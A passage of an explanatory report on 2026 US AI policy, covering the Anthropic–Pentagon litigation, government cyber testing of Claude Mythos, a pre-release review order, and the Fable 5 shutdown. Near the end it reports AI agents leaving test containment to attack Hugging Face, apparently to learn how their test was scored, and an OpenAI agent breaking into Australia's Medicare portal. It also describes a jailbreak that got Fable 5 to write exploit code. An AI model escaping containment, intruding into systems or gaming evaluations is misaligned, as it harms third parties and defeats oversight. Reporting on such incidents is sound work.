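Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, a temporary order based on Anthropic's likelihood of winning. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* reproduces her reasoning that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". The much wider measures looked to her like punishment for criticising the government in the press. The injunction suspended those measures but did not require the Pentagon to buy anything.

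Anthropic asked the appeals court in Washington to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. A panel of three judges refused on 8 April, without deciding whether the designation was legal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI in the middle of a war. The panel agreed to hear the case quickly.

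Lin issued the final ruling on 27 August. The government's only justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum that Michael had dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Michael warned in the memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. Anthropic gave sworn evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that it can change the model only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving. The government offered no contrary evidence and stopped defending Michael's claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only its statement that it did not trust Anthropic.

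To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without them. It pointed out that it had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin replied that the government had also tolerated the restrictions for two years. Timing alone can't settle this, because the demand for a lawful-use clause and the public quarrel arose within a few months of each other. The memorandum is better evidence, since Michael wrote in it that the risk had risen because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

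Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before blacklisting it, and that a hearing would have exposed the mistake about remote access. She held that Anthropic did not meet the defence statute's definition. The Pentagon admitted procedural errors. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, because this deliberately affects how the product functions. RedState quotes him as calling such manipulation a "certainty" and accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions". He thought motive irrelevant because FASCSA refers to any person, while the defence statute refers to an adversary. This difference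 in wording meant that both rulings could stand.

The judges also needed evidence of a danger to national security. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied on the quarrel over the military operation and on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The refusal is weak evidence about military use, because Lin had found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Lin had also found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

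On retaliation, Katsas concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. He was reviewing only the FASCSA designation, whereas Lin was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which referred to "arrogance" and a "radical left" company. That explains some of the difference between their conclusions, though both designations relied on the same facts.

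Lin and Katsas also seem to contradict each other on whether Anthropic can enforce its limits. Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means to enforce. Katsas, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Lin was describing a model already on a military network. Katsas's worry makes more sense for the next model, which Anthropic could train to refuse more requests. Pentagon testers might catch the added refusals, but they could not test every possible request in advance.

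Katsas's reasoning applies too broadly, because all the major developers train their models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, an official can call any of them a risk, and might choose one that has been difficult in negotiations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in dissent. She thought Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must either accept the Secretary's demands or be branded a security threat.

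On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into "one that presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed elsewhere. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

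For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, while Lin's injunction blocks the government-wide ban. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that contractors need to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's amendment for classified networks is dated 27 February, the same day as Trump's order against Anthropic. OpenAI announced that it had kept its own limits, which prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions that need a human's approval.

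The contract wording that OpenAI published is less absolute. It allows all lawful purposes, then rules out independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This wording adds no requirement for human control beyond those existing rules. The surveillance passage likewise refers to the Fourth Amendment and existing intelligence law.

After criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it was adding a promise that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking them with data bought from commercial brokers. The limit on purchased data is the part most likely to restrict something the law permits, because the government can often buy such data legally. But the word "intentionally" leaves out what an analyst gathers by accident, and the promise is worded as consistent with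 applicable law, so the government could argue that it adds nothing to existing law.

OpenAI says a later, looser Pentagon directive would not loosen its contract, because the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. A court might accept that, but someone would first have to sue. OpenAI could do so, or end the contract, if it learned of a violation. A person the Pentagon had watched would probably have no rights under the contract, because they are not a party to it.

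OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. It posts cleared engineers, and it says it provides the models through the cloud and keeps control of its own filters. These arrangements could give OpenAI a better view of how the Pentagon uses its models than Anthropic ever had with Claude. It is hard to judge how well they work while the amendment's "System Oversight" section remains blacked out. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was a rival who had just lost the business, but the published wording does leave the government a lot of discretion.

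The September ruling is awkward for OpenAI because filters that stop a model from performing a military task also affect how the product functions. If OpenAI ever used such filters to block a lawfully ordered task, the Pentagon could make the same argument against it that it made against Anthropic.

### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

The Pentagon's case begins with democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier of an important technology could prohibit its use in lawful missions it disapproved of, military policy would depend partly on company managers' views and would shift when the managers changed.

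In practice, it isn't obvious where surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, or how much human involvement stops a weapon from being autonomous. A commander defending a base against missiles may have only seconds to respond and cannot wait for a supplier's lawyers. Michael says Anthropic told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had also filed a brief on the Pentagon's side in Washington.

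Amodei gives a different account, according to NDTV Profit. He accepts that the military makes operational decisions and says his exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". Even on Michael's account, Anthropic was offering to relax its limits on request, and it had no means of stopping a deployed model if the Pentagon didn't call. "Veto" is therefore too strong a word, though the arrangement is clumsy for a battlefield.

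The word would fit better if the Pentagon had no other supplier. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on its classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, so for a while its refusal mattered more than usual. But Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and several of them soon signed agreements. If the military could not manage without one company's product, the Defense Production Act would at least let the government make that argument openly. Hegseth threatened to use the act, then chose a measure based on the opposite premise, that Anthropic was too dangerous to keep as a supplier.

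The Pentagon also said it wanted neither of the forbidden uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department does not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. The Pentagon can reply that it was defending the principle that the government decides the limits on use, and that conceding it once would encourage other suppliers to demand their own, which is a reasonable ground for buying elsewhere.

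Anthropic's simplest argument is that a seller may turn down terms it dislikes. Almost everyone in the dispute accepts this. Thayer writes that a company may "decline its business" with the government, and Lin held that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. The disagreement is about what happens to a company that refuses. Losing the contract is the ordinary result, but barring the company from other firms' contracts, or ordering its customers to drop it, needs a further reason. The reason most specific to Anthropic was the claim that it could disable Claude remotely, which turned out to be false.

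Anthropic's second argument, that it knows where its model is unreliable, is strong for autonomous weapons. A developer sees failures in training and testing that a customer may never come across. But the Pentagon knows its own weapons and missions better than Anthropic does, and Anthropic cannot see how Claude performs on classified tasks. The argument also supports a limit only until the model becomes reliable, which can be tested. The two sides could have agreed on a performance standard, with trials that both could inspect, and revisited the limit as models improved.

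This argument gives much less support to the limit on surveillance, where the main danger is that Claude would work well. For that limit, Anthropic relied on the gap in the law that Senator Warren described for commercial datasets. Officials used to have too few staff to read all the files, which restricted what they could do with them, and legislators have not decided whether they want AI to remove that restriction. The concern is sound, but it does not follow that a company should decide in Congress's place. Amodei's public statement referred to democratic values, which showed that the judgement was political as well as technical. Still, Anthropic's limit applied only to its own product, and Congress could have passed a law at any time to allow or ban such surveillance.

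### A limit the company cannot observe

If the Pentagon had conceded in February, Anthropic would have had a contract with two prohibitions but almost no way to know whether anyone obeyed them. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, recorded risk scores for those prompts, but only the government could see the scores.

The Pentagon would have decided whether a given use counted as mass surveillance. Anthropic would have heard about it only if an official, contractor or journalist told the company. Inspectors general and congressional committees with the right clearances could have checked. Anthropic could in theory have sued or withdrawn, though a suit over classified operations would be slow and difficult.

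A written prohibition like that can still give a cautious military lawyer who reads the contract a reason to stop a project. Officials who want an exception can request one, which leaves a record, and an inspector general can compare what happened with the contract's wording. These checks depend on people inside the government who want to follow the rules, and they would do little against leaders determined to ignore them.

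An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in the January operation, and Michael then cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. That gives a supplier's staff good reason not to ask. Anthropic could build its limits into the model itself, where they would work without anyone watching, but the D.C. Circuit called that manipulation. A company on a classified network must therefore rely on promises it can't check or on technical limits that may get it excluded.

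### Whether "lawful" is enough

The government lawyers who first interpret a lawful-use clause often work in secret, and a court can correct them later only if someone who knows what happened has the right to sue. For example, from 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a law about business records, with the approval of executive lawyers and a court that sat in secret. The collection counted as lawful in practice for nine years, until a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the law did not authorise it. Edward Snowden had revealed the programme two years earlier.

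The Anthropic dispute is evidence of how carefully these officials read the law. Hegseth announced that military contractors could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic. His department's lawyers then told a judge that the designation was much narrower than that, and she found no legal basis for the wider ban. Anthropic knew exactly what the government had done to it and could pay for lawyers in two cities, yet it took a month to get the first court order and six months to get a final ruling. Someone whose data an AI system has searched is less able to go to court, because they usually won't know about the search.

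The gap is even wider for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon could revise its own directive to allow a use it now prohibits, without a vote in Congress.

Still, a company's judgement is not a good replacement. Anthropic's definition of mass surveillance is as open to argument as the government's, and the public has no say in it. A lawful-use clause would be much easier to defend if Congress had passed laws on bulk data and autonomous weapons, and if someone outside the Pentagon could see how it used the models.

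## Claude Mythos Preview and government testing before release

Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day before an appeals court refused to suspend the company's designation as a supply chain risk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and chose who could use it, and the US government soon wanted a say in that choice.

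### What British testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body with its own technical staff, had early access to Mythos Preview. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that the institute has run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with earlier models.

Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete the hardest, expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded at these 73 percent of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

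Each of those challenges tests a single skill, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

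Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it handles industrial systems. In May the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the results: six successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones, and three in ten at Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six successes at The Last Ones could be partly luck.

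The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The testers had also told it to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

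The results came sooner than the institute's forecasts implied. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that pace by a wide margin, though two models are too few to show a new trend.

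Such attacks, like the work of Rostoum's imagined Arabic linguist, used to need scarce experts, and few employers besides intelligence agencies could keep many of them. Some criminal groups and spyware companies could also break into networks by using flaws nobody else knew about. But Anthropic could now run as many copies of Mythos Preview as it had computers for.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, an early-access programme for organisations that would use the model to find and repair software flaws. Partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic reasoned that other developers would probably build similar models soon, so defenders should use the time before then.

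Anthropic chose the first recipients of Claude Mythos Preview, numbering about 50. Around the start of May, it planned to add another 70, but the White House objected. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI, officials objected because they were worried about national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government.

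The second reason suggests that US agencies were already using Mythos or intended to. At that time the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products from its systems as a security risk. Anthropic lists two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and unnamed national security agencies as US bodies it worked with that spring on policy for such models. The list does not show which of them could use Mythos.

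It is also unclear what legal power the White House had to limit the programme. Its objection did not last long. Mondaq reports that on 2 June Anthropic announced an expansion from roughly 50 organisations to 200, well above the 120 or so that officials had opposed a month earlier. On the same day, President Trump signed an order that gave the government a formal role in choosing who receives models like Mythos.

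### The order of 2 June

In early May, Trump administration officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft of the AI executive order would have made vetting before release mandatory. In late May, the White House invited AI executives to a signing of the order, then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

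The text that Trump eventually signed, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process for what it calls "covered frontier models":

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and set a threshold.
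2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model passes the threshold, after consulting CISA and officials in the White House and Pentagon. A model that passes is a covered frontier model.
3. A developer that wants to take part can ask the government whether a model still under development will qualify.
4. If it qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
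5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The agencies had 60 days to set this up. The order also states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models.

The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days cover only the time before the release to partners. The order sets no period between that release and the public one, so the total delay could be much longer than a month. The order also does not specify what happens if the government's testers find something alarming. Because the framework is voluntary, they can presumably only try to persuade the developer to wait.

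The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, according to Mondaq. Under its final section, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A water company therefore can't use the order to challenge its exclusion from the list, nor can a developer use it to challenge the NSA's assessment of its model.

The draft that Trump declined to sign in May was nearly identical but would have given the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Mondaq describes the final 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

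Cutting the period by two thirds gives testers less time to build new tests when a model does something unexpected. But a 90-day review, besides adding delay, might end with a report on a model the developer had already replaced. UK AISI's results for Mythos changed within about a month because Anthropic had produced a newer version. The order does not require developers to submit the version they finally release.

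BGR also noted that the signed order added the Commerce Department to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Commerce houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US body with the most obvious experience of testing frontier models by agreement with their developers. But under the order Commerce is only consulted, and an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon makes the decision on each model.

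### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two products built on the same new model: Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and went to the general public. The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

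Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred every foreign national from both products, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The directive did not order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both products off for everyone.

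The directive did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A report by researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, had prompted the directive. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

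Anthropic responded to that report in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It ran the same problems on older and weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. The company argued that if a minor jailbreak were enough reason to recall a product, no developer could release a new frontier model.

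Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has a better argument than the company's account suggests. GPT-5.5 had no hidden ability like that of Mythos. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to sell openly. An official who learned of one small gap in them might reasonably worry that someone would soon find a larger one.

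That argument supports a quick investigation more than an immediate ban. Before the launch, the US government and UK AISI both helped test Fable's safeguards, and no tester found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. CAISI later tested the old safeguards alongside the new ones, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the original product was probably safe enough to leave on sale while the two sides talked.

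The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress". Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the standoff to one new filter that targets the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

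Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. Officials could see who was getting Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5, and they seem to have trusted a list of approved users more than a filter.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, warn officials about serious jailbreaks, and show them its reports on misuse before publication. It also promised to lend technical staff to work beside government evaluators and to supply computing power for their tests. Some of this continued earlier work, but a company whose main product is offline is in a weak position to bargain. The promised help will also make government testers partly dependent on the company they are testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called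 the result a "fragile truce".

The order of 2 June did not prevent any of this. Its bar on licensing covers only what that section authorises, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. A developer would also find such a directive hard to challenge in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export control statute, exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary court review of agency action. By contrast, Anthropic had been able to challenge the Pentagon's designation in two courts.

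### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went through a milder version of this. On 26 June it announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. At first, only a small group of vetted partners, whose details OpenAI had given to the authorities, would get the model, according to *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that he had told his staff officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Such approval goes further than the order, which describes a joint choice of partners. The agencies were still writing the framework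 at the time, so the two sides had no agreed procedure to follow. OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step and said this level of government control should not become permanent.

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline, but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies the next day. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would see the details.

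Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found that nobody outside the process knew who might count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one. By September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking for the framework to be published, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished, and no public version seems to have been released by early December.

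It makes sense to keep the benchmark itself secret, because developers could train for a published test and attackers might learn from it which skills the NSA considers most dangerous. But the order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process. Without revealing any test questions, the government could publish its rules on how it picks partners, how long a review lasts and how officials protect a company's trade secrets.

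OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first major test of the finished framework. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 3 September, a month after the meetings with industry, and said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The model went first to a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI planned to release it to paying ChatGPT users within days.

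The framework would lead to a phased launch, but a cautious company might choose one anyway. It isn't publicly clear whether the NSA director designated Astra a covered frontier model, how many days officials had with it, or whether they helped choose the first organisations. The same is true of other models, since the government appears not to have published a list of those it has reviewed. GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 both went to recipients whom officials had approved or at least knew about, but that was before the framework existed. This leaves very little public information for judging whether the arrangement works.

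### The testers in Washington and London

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. By then, Anthropic had been working with US government testers for nearly two years. UK AISI also depends on companies' consent, because Parliament has not given it the power to demand a model.

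| | CAISI | UK AISI | NSA review under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers | Executive order; developers may decline |
| Resources | $10 million a year; no permanent head in November 2026 | About eight times CAISI's budget; its own technical staff | Unknown |
| Publication | Stopped in 2026 | Publishes results for named models | Classified benchmark, unpublished framework |
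| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

The budget figures come from the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which also reports that CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April and that the replacement resigned a few months later. The head of its parent institute now runs CAISI as acting director. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had told federal officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

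The loss of CAISI's public reports matters more than the turnover. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told CAISI to pause the reports while agencies carried out Trump's latest AI order. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In the Fable case, for example, CAISI tested both sets of safeguards, but the public knows its opinion mainly from one sentence in a blog post by the company that made them. UK AISI, by contrast, published its numbers for Mythos, along with the model's failures and the ways its own tests were too easy.

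Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics or the industry will influence CAISI's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, and without published reports, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the findings had changed.

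Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has the formal power to stop a release, but CAISI has more influence. It belongs to the department that imposed the export controls on Fable 5, and it reviewed the new safeguards before the department lifted them, so a bad result from CAISI could have kept the product offline. UK AISI has no similar influence. It had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users still lost access because of a decision in Washington.

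### Can officials use early access to reward and punish?

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned when the order appeared that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. A bank that gets a model like Mythos first can repair its systems before attackers have anything comparable, and a developer whose partners are approved quickly starts earning sooner. An official could hurt a company by spending the full 30 days on its model but only a week on a rival's.

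Anthropic's experience gives this worry some support. The NSA director, who decides which models are covered, works in a department that was fighting Anthropic in court. The government restricted Fable 5 over results that Anthropic says GPT-5.5 could match, but GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February and still had to hold back GPT-5.6 four months later. If the government only wanted to punish Anthropic, it had no reason to delay OpenAI as well. However, OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a legal order with immediate effect. Officials could not have asked Anthropic to delay a product that was already on sale, though they could have called the company before sending the directive. The two cases are consistent with both favouritism and improvisation by officials.

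Defenders of the order reply that nobody has to take part. They are right, since a developer can ignore the framework and release its model without breaking any rule in the order. They can also argue that somebody has to decide who gets a dangerous model first. Before June, Anthropic alone made that decision, and it had a commercial interest in the outcome. Government officials should know more than a software company about which power stations and hospitals are most exposed. The order also specifically mentions rural hospitals and community banks, which a developer looking for large customers might overlook.

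A developer that declines to take part will still deal with the same government on other matters. According to Mondaq's analysis, participation may become nearly compulsory in practice, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's reading, likewise calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much official machinery it creates. After 12 June, every developer also knew that Commerce could take a model off the market in an afternoon. The defenders' best evidence would be a company that refused a review, released a powerful model and suffered nothing for it, but no such case is publicly known.

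Smaller open-source developers may face expectations designed for companies that keep their models on their own servers, and they can't read them. Stan reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can run a copy. Staged release makes little sense for them because the first partner to receive the weights could pass them on, and no directive can recall a published copy.

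Both companies that have been through the process want firmer rules. OpenAI asked for a repeatable procedure. Anthropic went further and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that applies equally to all frontier developers and through an open process based on technical evidence. Anthropic's proposal would give officials more formal power than the June order does, but it would also require them to give reasons, which a company could dispute.

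## The agent intrusions of 2026 and the White House accord

The June order lets officials test a model shortly before release, if its developer agrees. But several security incidents of 2026 happened earlier in development, while developers were still training or testing their models. They involved AI agents working with little supervision. Some of these agents left the systems they were meant to stay in and broke into other organisations' computers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

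A victim of such an intrusion has no contract with the developer about the test, so it has no contractual right to a warning, an explanation or compensation. It must rely on the general law and on what the developer chooses to tell it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

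OpenAI released that report on 26 August, along with reports by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. It looked at the agents' written reasoning as well as their behaviour, though a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why it acted.

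The outside reports gave the public a more reliable account than OpenAI's own. But METR and Redwood are private organisations, so they could not have forced OpenAI to cooperate or penalised it for what they found.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case became public more slowly. Much of what is known comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in Parliament on 23 November at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them in a timeline.

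On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending at the company's request. It lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. It took public and non-public data, and nobody in Australia noticed.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing.

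The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the intrusion and about another 29 to report it. The Australian government was at fault for the nine-day delay that followed, although OpenAI could have shortened it by phoning a senior official. The company had contacts at that level. Defence Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally told, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of an Australian news story. It isn't clear whether Altman knew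 about the intrusion when they met.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public later in September. He told Altman that Australia was extremely concerned, and Altman admitted that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on one by the BBC. In early October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on AI. He also described new internal measures against rogue agents, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

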